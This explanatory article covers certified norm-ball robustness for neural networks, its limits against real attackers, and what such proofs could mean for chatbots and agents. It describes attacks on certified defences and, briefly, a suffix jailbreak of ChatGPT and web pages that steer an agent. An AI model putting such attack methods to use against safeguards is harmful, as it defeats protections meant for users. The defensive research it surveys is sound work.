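# Certified norm-ball robustness and the safety of advanced AI

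## What a norm-ball certificate proves

Certified robustness is a branch of machine-learning research that proves limits on how much a small change to an input can alter a neural network's output. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which compute a score for each possible class (cat, truck and so on) from a picture's pixel values and output the class with the highest score. A typical result is a proof that, for one picture, no alteration below a fixed size can change the output class. How much such proofs matter for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, is an open question. Today these models are usually large transformers, which process text as a sequence of word fragments (tokens), generate text and act through software tools.

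*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of the field, traces the subject to a weakness that two research groups found independently around 2013. Someone who can choose how to alter an input can make many trained networks err with a change too small for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In a well-known case, a network classifies a picture of a panda as a gibbon after faint, carefully chosen noise is added. Random noise of the same strength seldom has this effect, so a network can do well on ordinary test pictures and still fail badly in the worst case.

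Early defences were empirical. The most successful, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data. The evidence for such a defence is that known attacks fail against it, and this kind of evidence has proved unreliable. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many of the defences accepted at a machine-learning conference that year turned out to be inadequate soon after the organisers announced the acceptances. A proof of robustness does not depend on which attacks are known.

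A robustness proof needs a measure of how large a change to the input is. A picture is a list of numbers, and so is a change δ to it. The ℓp norm of δ is (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + …)^(1/p). With p = 2, this is straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, it approaches the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest change to any one number. The norm ball of radius ε around an input x contains every input whose distance from x is at most ε. A threat model defines which changes an attacker may make. In this field it is usually a norm ball, though that choice has critics.

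*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier as locally robust at x if it returns the same class for every input in the ball of radius ε around x. A certificate is a proof of this for one x and one ε. A program that issues certificates is sound if it never issues a false one. It is complete if it also produces an adversarial example whenever it withholds a certificate. An incomplete program sometimes withholds a certificate where the classifier is robust, so a missing certificate may mean only that the method was too weak to prove robustness.

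Researchers evaluate a whole classifier by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and that also have a certificate at the chosen radius. If the certifier is sound, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs that are both correctly labeled and robust. Empirical robustness, which is accuracy under the attacks tried so far, gives an upper bound on that share because a better attack may be found later.

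### The margin certificate

The simplest certificate needs two quantities. One is the margin m, the gap between the highest score and the second highest, which a single run of the network supplies. The other is a Lipschitz bound K, a number such that the scores never move more than K times as far as the input. If F(x) is the list of scores, then for every change δ

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂.

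Tsuzuku and colleagues derived a safe radius from these two. Suppose that δ shifts the winning score by a and some rival's score by b. Both shifts are part of the total movement of the scores, so a² + b² is at most K²‖δ‖₂². The gap between winner and rival shrinks by at most |a| + |b|. For a fixed value of a² + b², that sum is largest when the two shifts are equal in size, and it then comes to √2 · √(a² + b²). The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · K · ‖δ‖₂. It was at least m to begin with, so no rival can overtake the winner as long as

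‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 · K).

The factor √2 accounts for the attacker's best case, in which a change lowers the top class's score and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. For other ℓp norms, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) replaces √2 with 2^(1−1/p), which is 2 for ℓ∞, and measures K in the matching norm.

Brau and colleagues plot an example on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Their network is 1-Lipschitz, so its design guarantees K = 1. The certified radius at this photograph is about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34, since 0.34 / 1.414 = 0.24. This is larger than the usual CIFAR-10 test radius of 36/255, or 0.141, which requires a margin of only 0.20.

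In the paper's comparison, an ordinary network, a ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 on the same photograph, thirty times that of the 1-Lipschitz network, but this margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. That is a drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance, whereas the 1-Lipschitz network's margin can fall by at most 1.41. A large margin is not evidence of robustness unless K is known and small.

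A radius of 36/255 is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Each value is a whole number of grey levels from 0 to 255, and researchers divide it by 255 before measuring distance. An attacker can therefore change one value by 36 grey levels, or all 3,072 by about 0.65 of a level each (36 divided by the square root of 3,072). Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so if each altered value changes by one level, the attacker can alter at most 1,296 values, about 42% of them. That still leaves far too many possible changes to test one at a time.

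### Three families of methods

Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer and computes, at each layer, a region that contains every value the layer can take for inputs in the ball. If one class scores highest everywhere in the final region, the network is certified on that ball. The regions are usually larger than necessary. Suppose that two values in one layer each lie between 0 and 1 and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Simple interval arithmetic puts the result between −1 and 1, even if the two values always move together and the true difference is always 0. Exact solvers avoid this overestimate by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Once the solver fixes whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the network is linear and easy to check, but n ReLUs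 can produce 2^n cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Their solver handled networks of 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the problem stays hard even with a single hidden layer. Current tools combine the two approaches. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates bounds and splits cases to tighten them. The benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the vision transformers had only two and three layers.

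Lipschitz-bounded networks make the margin certificate usable by controlling K. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector; for ReLU, it is 1. In an ordinary network, this bound is far too high. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that it was about forty times the true constant in one small image network, where the median certified radius was 0.012. After they trained the same network to keep margins large relative to K, the ratio fell to 1.42 and the median radius rose to 1.02. Later designs fix the constant in advance, and Brau and colleagues sort them by where they impose the constraint. Some add a penalty to the training loss, which only brings the weights close to satisfying the constraint. Others compute the weights from free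 parameters by a formula that rules out any stretching, or use an optimiser that keeps the weight matrices length-preserving at every step. Computing a certificate then takes one run of the network. Standard self-attention, the central operation of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method does not apply to unmodified transformers.

Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size or internal design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the top class wins with probability at least p_A, and no other class exceeds p_B, the new classifier's answer is constant within an ℓ2 radius of (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Here σ is the standard deviation of the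 noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. Certification requires many samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per input, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs. They accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that the procedure would return a false radius. Even when every copy gets the same answer, that many samples certify a radius of only about four times σ. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network used alone. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is closely related to their own subject. After the Φ⁻¹ conversion, the smoothed probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, so the noise limits sensitivity to input changes, as the architecture does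 in a 1-Lipschitz network.

These are all theorems about exact real numbers, but a certifier is a program that computes with rounded ones. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of the reference code for one Lipschitz-based method uncovered exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. They also warn that a common algorithm for estimating how far a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early gives a K that is too small and a radius that is too large. Exact solvers have a related problem. Earlier editions of the verification competition allowed counterexamples a small numerical tolerance, and Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory verdicts on the same problem could then both count as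 correct. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs, but verdicts very close to a decision boundary still depend on the software that runs the network.

### Stability and correctness

A sound certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues write that if a classifier is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A classifier that labels every picture a cat has an unlimited certified radius everywhere. Proving correctness would require the true label at the moment of use, which is what the classifier is meant to provide.

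Certified accuracy is measured on a labeled test set. It estimates how often answers to similar pictures will be both correct and stable, but it doesn't establish whether the answer to any particular new picture is correct. A certificate can still be useful on a new picture. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that run the certifier on each incoming input and abstain when it finds no certificate. If an attacker has altered a picture by less than ε, the original lies inside the ball around the altered version, so a certificate for the altered version proves that the alteration did not change the classifier's answer. If the classifier was wrong about the original, however, it gives the same wrong answer to the altered version, and that answer is certified.

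### How a frontier model differs

An image classifier receives a fixed-length list of numbers and returns one of a small set of labels. A frontier model differs from this in four ways.

- Its text input is made of discrete tokens. Luo and colleagues note that ℓp distance does not directly apply to text, and they discuss counting edits instead. Attackers also have no need to keep their changes faint: Mangal and colleagues reproduce an attack that broke ChatGPT's safeguards by appending a string of gibberish to a request. Many frontier models accept pictures too, and pixel distances do apply there.
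- Its output is long. Choosing the next token resembles classification, with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes, but a reply can chain thousands of these choices, each of which depends on the ones before. Models also commonly pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies with no attacker involved.
- It uses tools. Web pages, files and the results of programs arrive while the model is working, so there is no single input around which to draw a ball. The harm, if there is any, may come from an action on an outside system and not from the text.
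- It has no single correct label. Many different replies can serve a request equally well. Under the definition of local robustness a harmless rewording counts as a failure, and a dangerous reply that never varies counts as a success.

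## How well a norm ball describes real attacks

A certificate covers only changes inside its norm ball, so its security value depends on whether attackers stay inside. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that attackers have little reason to do so. The group found nearly the same rules in more than fifty papers on defences: the attacker receives a randomly drawn input, may add any change up to a fixed norm, and wins if the classifier errs. The group looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an invisible change, but could not find a compelling example.

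Mangal and colleagues, who defend the norm ball, describe two complaints about it as a threat model. Critics say it is too weak, because real attackers can make changes outside the ball, and also too strong, because altering every pixel at will requires complete control of the model's input, which few attackers have.

### What real attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

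| What the attacker may submit | Example | Is there an original input? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that people cannot tell from the original | None found | Yes |
| Any altered version that keeps the content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, altered to get past a copyright filter | Yes |
| Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras and guards | No |
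| Anything that carries a given payload | Spam, or malware that must still run | No |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face | No |

At best, the norm ball approximates the top row, which covers invisible changes. People watching a pirated boxing match put up with cropping and thick borders, so the pirate doesn't need to keep changes faint. A spammer writes a message from scratch, so there is no original to center a ball on. Even for invisible changes, the norm ball fits poorly because ℓp distance is a bad measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change in any ℓp norm.

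A common example in the defence literature is a stop sign, slightly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over. That takes no expertise and works in any light. The car's designers have to cope with missing signs anyway.

In what the paper calls the test set attack, an attacker alters nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees on this point in a separate passage. He argues that the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat one, and that designers should estimate how often attackers will be present. In a comparison that the paper reproduces, one defended model does better than an undefended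 one only if attackers who stay within the norm ball are present at least 7.1% of the time.

Goodfellow had also helped to start the field. According to the paper, he and two colleagues intended ℓp adversarial examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 it had not. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Its designers had trained it against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, leaving each digit and its immediate surroundings intact. The digits stayed legible, but the defence failed on every one. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of how it worked. The defence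 was not certified, but a certificate at radius 0.3 would not have covered these changes either.

### The small ball as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues accept that the norm ball leaves out most of what attackers can do, but argue that robustness inside it is a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. A change too faint to see carries no meaning, so a classifier that reacts to it must be relying on something irrelevant, like one that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. They also doubt that larger models and more data will fix this, since adversarial examples lie outside the natural data that training sets come from.

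This reply is sound but limited for image classifiers. Failing the test counts against a classifier, but passing it doesn't show that the classifier resists other attacks. The reply also answers half of the original complaint. A proof that holds against someone who controls every pixel also holds against someone who controls a few, so an overly strong threat model does not make a certificate false. The classifier may lose accuracy by resisting changes that nobody can make, though researchers disagree about whether this loss is necessary.

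The second reply is that norm-ball methods can also certify changes that do not fit in a small ball of pixels. Rotating a picture by ten degrees moves it a long way in pixel space, but the angle alone describes the change. A range of angles is a one-dimensional ball, and a certifier can bound the network's output over that range. In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) did this by adapting randomized smoothing to particular transformations, and reached 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet against rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

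This works for any transformation that a few numbers can describe, such as the one-pixel shift, but not for the toppled stop sign or the redrawn background. An early paper on certified training, *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), listed attacks beyond simple norm bounds as future work and cited specially made glasses that had fooled face-recognition software. Later researchers have tried distance measures that better match human perception and sets of changes learned by generative models.

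### When the true label changes inside the ball

Enlarging a norm ball to cover attacks that a smaller one misses can also bring in images of other classes. Gilmer and colleagues noticed that, in their MNIST test, a ball wide enough to include their altered backgrounds would also include pictures of other digits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into an attack in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

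Write f(x) for the classifier's answer and O(x) for the label that people would give. An ordinary adversarial example changes f and leaves O alone. An invariance adversarial example is an input x* within distance ε of x for which

f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) ≠ O(x).

An attack can change what a picture shows without changing the classifier's output. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a picture of another class. If the classifier is right about x and its certified radius there is larger than ε*(x), the certificate proves that the classifier is wrong somewhere inside the ball, because the ball contains a picture of another class that gets the same label as x.

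No choice of radius solves this problem, because some harmless changes, such as a slight shift, are larger in norm than ε*(x). If the radius is below ε*(x), the classifier can still fail on these changes, but a radius above ε*(x) requires it to keep the same label even when the true class changes.

To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits in two ways. A program searched the data for a digit of another class that came close to the original after small rotations and shifts, then used it to construct a change within the limit. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

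| Largest change to any pixel | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% successful | 26% successful |
| 0.4 | 37% successful | 88% successful |

The group then tested a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. The proof was correct, and the network gave the original label for 96% of the 100 digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4, in line with its certificates. But it agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of those digits. On the hand-altered digits it agreed with them 12% of the time, about the rate of guessing among ten classes.

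Undefended networks did better on this test. When the program's alterations of up to 0.3 changed the label people gave, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained against changes of that size never did. When the group trained networks against increasingly large changes, agreement with people fell as robustness rose. The samples are small, but the trend was consistent.

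A radius of 0.4 is extreme because it lets an attacker move every pixel by 40% of the distance from black to white. At 0.5, any picture could become a uniform grey. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network can be stable over so wide a range and still score well on the test set because it relies on features that happen to predict the label in a clean data set and are very hard to disturb. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, though it has little to do with what makes it one. Training on rotated and shifted copies of the images made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did so less often than an undefended network.

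Certified radii for photographs are much smaller than the changes that alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures, whereas the usual target radius for certified networks on that data set is 2/255 or 8/255. In their ℓ2 example, replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple is a change of size 19, more than a hundred times the common test radius of 36/255. Invariance errors therefore limit how far certified radii for photographs can usefully grow, but they are not yet a serious fault in the existing certificates.

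Mangal and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the true label is constant throughout the ball around each natural input. Their theorem that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack depends on this assumption. The hand-altered digits violate it at radius 0.4, so the theorem applies only to smaller balls.

They also argue that nothing better is available, because nobody can formally define when two pictures mean the same thing. A second network could check this, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate worthless. Tramèr and colleagues prove a related result about distances that always place pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it and one labelled example of each class could classify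 a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest example.

Critics and defenders of the norm ball agree that no distance measures similarity perfectly, but they draw opposite conclusions. Mangal and colleagues keep the ball because proofs need a formal definition of similarity. Gilmer and colleagues would start from attacks on real systems and give up the proof where it doesn't fit those attacks. Without a perfect distance, it is reasonable to use a crude one for small changes, where it is nearly always right, but not to read much into a certificate at a large radius.

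### Valid certificates for wrong answers

Researchers developed certified defences in the hope of ending a cycle in which one group proposed a defence and another broke it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that three papers alone had shown to be weaker than first reported. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked whether a proof could end this cycle. For a small MNIST network with one hidden layer, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the test error above 35%. Mangal and colleagues still count ending the cycle as a main reason to prefer proofs.

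In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited the assumption that attackers keep their changes small. Their Shadow Attack searches for a change that produces a wrong label. It penalises rough texture, shifts in overall colour and differences between the colour channels, but sets no limit on the norm. The result is a smooth pattern of lightening and darkening that looks natural. Against randomized smoothing, the attack searches for an image whose noisy copies nearly all receive the same wrong label, because that agreement produces a large certified radius.

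The attack succeeded on every picture for which the smoothed classifier had given an answer. On CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the attacked pictures had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the unaltered ones. The attack was less effective on ImageNet, where the two averages were about equal at noise level 0.25, and at 1.0 the attacked pictures had the smaller average radius, 0.64 against 1.04. The researchers also attacked networks certified by bound propagation. For nine small networks with a radius of 8/255, an average of 33% of attacked pictures were misclassified and certified, while only 28% of natural pictures were correctly classified and certified.

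All of these certificates are correct. If a clean picture has certified radius r₁ and an attacked version with a different label has certified radius r₂, the two balls cannot overlap, because a shared point would need two labels. So the attacker must have moved the picture by at least r₁ + r₂. With the CIFAR-10 averages above, that minimum is about 1.1, or eight times the common test radius. Spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, a change of that size shifts each value by roughly five grey levels, which is easy to overlook in a smooth shadow.

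Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, found that the changes can be smaller still. They altered only the regions that most influence the classifier, and followed the natural outlines of objects. On ImageNet, this produced false labels with large certified radii even against DensePure, a defence that uses a generative model to remove noise before classifying. DensePure was the most resistant of the three defences they tested. Attackers could also choose the false label, though this was harder.

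Proofs therefore do end the cycle of attacks and defences inside the ball. If the certifier's code is correct, no search algorithm, however good, will find an adversarial example there. Attacks outside the ball can still succeed, so security depends on which ball the defender chooses. This is still an improvement on empirical defences, because an attacker has to break an assumption that the defender stated in advance.

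### Attacks that exploit the certifier

If a system abstains when it finds no certificate, an attacker who stays inside the ball can make it reject inputs that it would have classified correctly, as Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Suppose that a clean picture is 1.5ε from the nearest input with a different label, and the attacker moves it by ε in that direction. The classifier's answer is unchanged, but the nearest differently labelled input is now only 0.5ε away, so the check at radius ε fails and the system abstains.

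To guarantee that an attacker cannot make the system abstain, the clean picture needs a certified radius of 2ε. The CIFAR-10 photograph's certified radius of 0.24 is above the usual test radius of 0.141 but below twice that value. Its certificate guarantees that an attacker with a budget of 0.141 cannot make the system give a different answer, but not that the system will answer at all. Mangal and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the degradation attacks, concede the point in a footnote. Certified accuracy at radius ε thus overstates how often a system that can abstain will be useful under attack.

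An attacker who can tamper with training can do more damage. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes a hidden trigger that leaves the label unchanged but removes the certificate. In tests on MNIST, the trigger lowered the share of pictures with certified answers by up to 85 percentage points, while accuracy and certification on pictures without it stayed normal. How much this matters depends on what happens when the system abstains. A photo-sorting program can skip a picture, but a vehicle that hands control to a person at every failed check may be in danger.

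Certificates can also help an attacker search for adversarial examples. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that skips the region within the original image's certified radius, because that region contains no adversarial examples. Once the attack reaches a misclassified point, it computes the certified radius there. Everything within that radius has the same wrong label, so the attack can move back towards the original image by that distance and still succeed. Against smoothed classifiers, the resulting changes were on average 11% smaller than those of competing attacks on MNIST, 12% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 52% smaller on ImageNet, although on ImageNet the method succeeded less often than a standard attack.

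Cullen and colleagues advise operators to keep certificates secret. This conflicts with the method's appeal, which is that others can check its claims. The danger of publishing them is also limited. The attack never finds an adversarial example inside a certified ball, and a smaller change helps only an attacker who needs to escape notice. Gilmer and colleagues could not find that need in practice.

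### What a user can conclude from a certificate

Most of these attacks do harm because people misunderstand what a certificate guarantees. A certificate does not show whether someone has already altered the input, and Cullen and colleagues stress that attacked inputs can receive certificates just as clean ones do. They worry that people outside the field will hear that a model is robust to adversarial examples and assume its certified answers are safe. A label such as "guaranteed" encourages this mistake, because the limits are in the definition of the ball, which most users will never see. These users want a guarantee that the answer is correct, and Brau and colleagues write that no current approach comes close to providing one.

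Even a well-informed buyer has little basis for choosing between certified systems. For example, one CIFAR-10 classifier might have certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and another at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The ℓ2 certificate covers a change of 36 grey levels to a single colour value, which the ℓ∞ certificate excludes. The ℓ∞ certificate covers a change of eight levels to all 3,072 values at once, which is an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 certificate's radius, so neither certificate implies the other. A smoothed classifier would also have a small chance of issuing a false certificate and would take much longer to answer. To choose, the buyer has to know what attackers are likely to do, which certified accuracy does not measure. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that certified defences are not widely used and that their practical effect remains unclear.

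### Chatbots and agents

For image classifiers, the norm ball can be defended on the narrow grounds that robustness to very small changes is worth having and that proof is the most reliable way to establish it. A chatbot's users, however, write the whole prompt. Someone who wants forbidden instructions has to ask for them in some form but is otherwise unconstrained, which places this attacker near the bottom of Gilmer and colleagues' table. Robustness to small changes is still a sensible minimum requirement for a chatbot, since a refusal should survive a spelling mistake, but meeting it would rule out very few of the attacks that people attempt. Pixel certificates could cover an image in the prompt, but an attacker who can also type may not need to use an image.

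The objection about labels that change inside the ball is stronger for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while changing the meaning of a photograph takes a large change in pixels. A one-word edit can turn an agent's instructions to transfer money into instructions not to transfer it, and a proof that the agent acts identically in both cases would show that it malfunctions. Invariance errors therefore appear at the smallest radius that text allows. Meanwhile, a complete rewording can leave a request's meaning intact. Some certificates for prompts describe changes by a few numbers, which helps with simple cases, such as an added suffix of limited length, but offers little against paraphrase or role-play.

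An agent that reads web pages faces an attacker who may control only one page. A norm ball around the agent's entire input fits this attacker poorly, because it allows small changes to the user's instructions, which the attacker cannot alter, and only small changes to the page, which the attacker can rewrite completely. A more realistic set of inputs would hold the instructions fixed and let the page vary without limit. The property to prove over that set would have to be that the agent never does certain things, whatever the page contains. Requiring the output to stay the same would be a mistake, since an agent that looks something up ought to answer differently when the page is different.

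An agent can abstain by stopping whenever a check fails, but then anyone who writes a page it reads can stop it by making the check fail. The test set attack also applies to chatbots. A user can try different prompts until one works, so the failure rate on unaltered prompts matters at least as much as stability around any one prompt.

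## Perceptual, Wasserstein and generative-model sets of changes

Besides norm balls, researchers have tried three main ways to define the changes that a certificate covers: distances computed by a neural network, a distance based on how far brightness has to move within a picture, and sets of altered pictures that a generative model can produce.

### Perceptual distance

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares what happens inside an image classifier when it processes two pictures. For each picture x, record the values that every layer computes. At each position in a layer, rescale the list of values to length 1, then divide by √(w·h), where w and h are the layer's width and height, so that large layers do not dominate. Joining all the results gives one long vector φ(x), and the distance is

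d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) proposed a threat model that contains every picture within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. To compare this distance with human judgement, they showed online workers pairs of pictures for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. The altered pictures came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Even when computed using a network with random weights, LPIPS distance matched people's judgements better than ℓ2 distance did.

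The group then used the new threat model for adversarial training and measured the resulting network's accuracy without certifying it. The tests used a 100-class subset of ImageNet and five attacks that were not used in training, including warped shapes and altered colours. The network classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for a network trained against ℓ2 changes and 0.5% for one trained against ℓ∞ changes. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower than an undefended network's, at 72.6% compared with 89.1%. An attack designed for the LPIPS ball reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

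A proof over an LPIPS ball is easy to get but may be of little use. If a classifier computes its scores from φ(x) alone, and the map from φ(x) to the scores has a Lipschitz bound of K, then the margin certificate holds in LPIPS distance out to a radius of m / (√2 · K), however φ behaves. But if a faint change to the pixels can move φ(x) a long way, the changed image falls outside the ball and the certificate doesn't cover it, even though research on adversarial examples began with such changes.

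Faint changes to a picture can make modern perceptual distances disagree with people. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) attacked DreamSim, a distance that combines features from three vision transformers. Each test example has a reference picture, two variations of it, and a record of which variation people judged closer to the reference. DreamSim agreed with people 96.16% of the time without an attack. When the attack changed the reference picture by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, agreement fell to 46.27%, worse than guessing. At a distance of 2.0, it fell below 1%.

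LipSim, their replacement, uses a 1-Lipschitz network f whose output always has length 1, and defines the distance between two pictures as

d(x, y) = 1 − f(x) · f(y).

If an attacker changes x by δ, then f(x) moves by at most ‖δ‖₂. Its product with f(y), a vector of length 1, changes by no more than that, so the distance changes by at most ‖δ‖₂ as well. The same reasoning gives a certificate for the choice between two variations. If a is the variation that LipSim picks and b is the other, the choice cannot change while the reference picture moves by less than

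R = (d(x, b) − d(x, a)) / ‖f(a) − f(b)‖₂.

The denominator is at most 2, the value used in the general margin formula, so the radius is at least as large as the one that formula gives. The last layer produces vectors of length 1 only if its input has length 1 or more. LipSim abstains when the input is shorter, but this never happened on the test set.

Transformer features come with no such Lipschitz guarantee, so Ghazanfari and colleagues could not build on DreamSim directly. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate its features and tuned that network on the human choices. The version with the best certificates agreed with people 82.89% of the time, about 13 percentage points less than DreamSim. Its answer was both correct and certified on 66.39% of the test set at radius 36/255, on 44.90% at twice that radius and on 23.46% at three times. A rule that always chose the first variation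 would score about 50% at every radius if people's choices were evenly split. Under actual attacks, LipSim did much better than the certificates guarantee. A version tuned for higher ordinary accuracy still agreed with people 72.20% of the time after changes of size 2.0.

LipSim's theorem limits the distance it can assign to two nearly identical pictures, but sets no minimum distance between pictures that look different. A network that gave every picture the same features would satisfy the theorem. Whether the distance matches human judgments of similarity is an empirical question, and it matches them 82.89% of the time. The certificate itself covers changes in a small ℓ2 ball, the set that perceptual distance was supposed to replace.

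### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one picture into another. The two pictures are first rescaled so that the pixel values of each add up to 1. Each way of moving the brightness has a total, which is the sum of every amount moved times the distance it travels. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total.

Take a single row of eleven pixels in which only the leftmost is lit.

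| Change | Wasserstein distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Move the light one pixel to the right | 1 | 1.41 |
| Move the light to the far end | 10 | 1.41 |
| Move a tenth of the light one pixel to the right | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The Wasserstein distance for the one-pixel shift is a tenth of that for the longest move. Both moves have an ℓ2 distance of 1.41, the greatest possible between any two pictures whose values add up to 1. Once the lit pixel has left its old position, ℓ2 distance does not depend on how far it moved.

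*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) gave the first certificate for this distance. It describes a change to a picture as a set of flows between neighbouring pixels. In the row above, moving the light one pixel takes a flow of 1 across one boundary, for a total of 1, and moving it to the far end takes a flow of 1 across each of ten boundaries, for a total of 10. These totals are the Wasserstein distances. In a two-dimensional picture, many combinations of flows produce the same change, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total, provided the distance between pixels is measured in horizontal and vertical steps. A Wasserstein ball on pictures therefore becomes an ℓ1 ball on flows, where ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and an existing smoothing certificate for ℓ1 applies.

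The smoothed classifier adds its noise to these flows. If σ is the strength of the noise and the top class wins with probability at least p, the answer is constant within a Wasserstein radius of

ρ = (σ/4) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

This version uses the straight-line distance between pixels, to match a previously published attack. With σ = 0.01 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.0115.

Noise on flows damages a picture less than noise on pixels. Suppose the total brightness of a square patch, k pixels on a side, helps to identify a digit. Independent pixel noise of variance σ² adds a variance of k²σ² to that total. Flow noise moves brightness between neighbouring pixels, so only flows across the patch's edge change the total, and they add a variance of 4kσ². For a patch ten pixels wide, the added variance is 40σ² with flow noise and 100σ² with pixel noise. On MNIST, the best median certified radius was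 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise.

A radius of 0.0132 allows an attacker to move only 1.3% of a digit's brightness by one pixel. Shifting the whole digit by one pixel is a Wasserstein distance of 1, about 76 times the radius, so the certificate does not cover the kind of harmless change that motivates using Wasserstein distance. On CIFAR-10 the best median radius was even smaller, at 0.000223. Adding more noise does not help much, because the underlying classifier must still recognise the noisy copies. At σ = 0.05 its accuracy on MNIST was 44%, and the median certified radius was zero.

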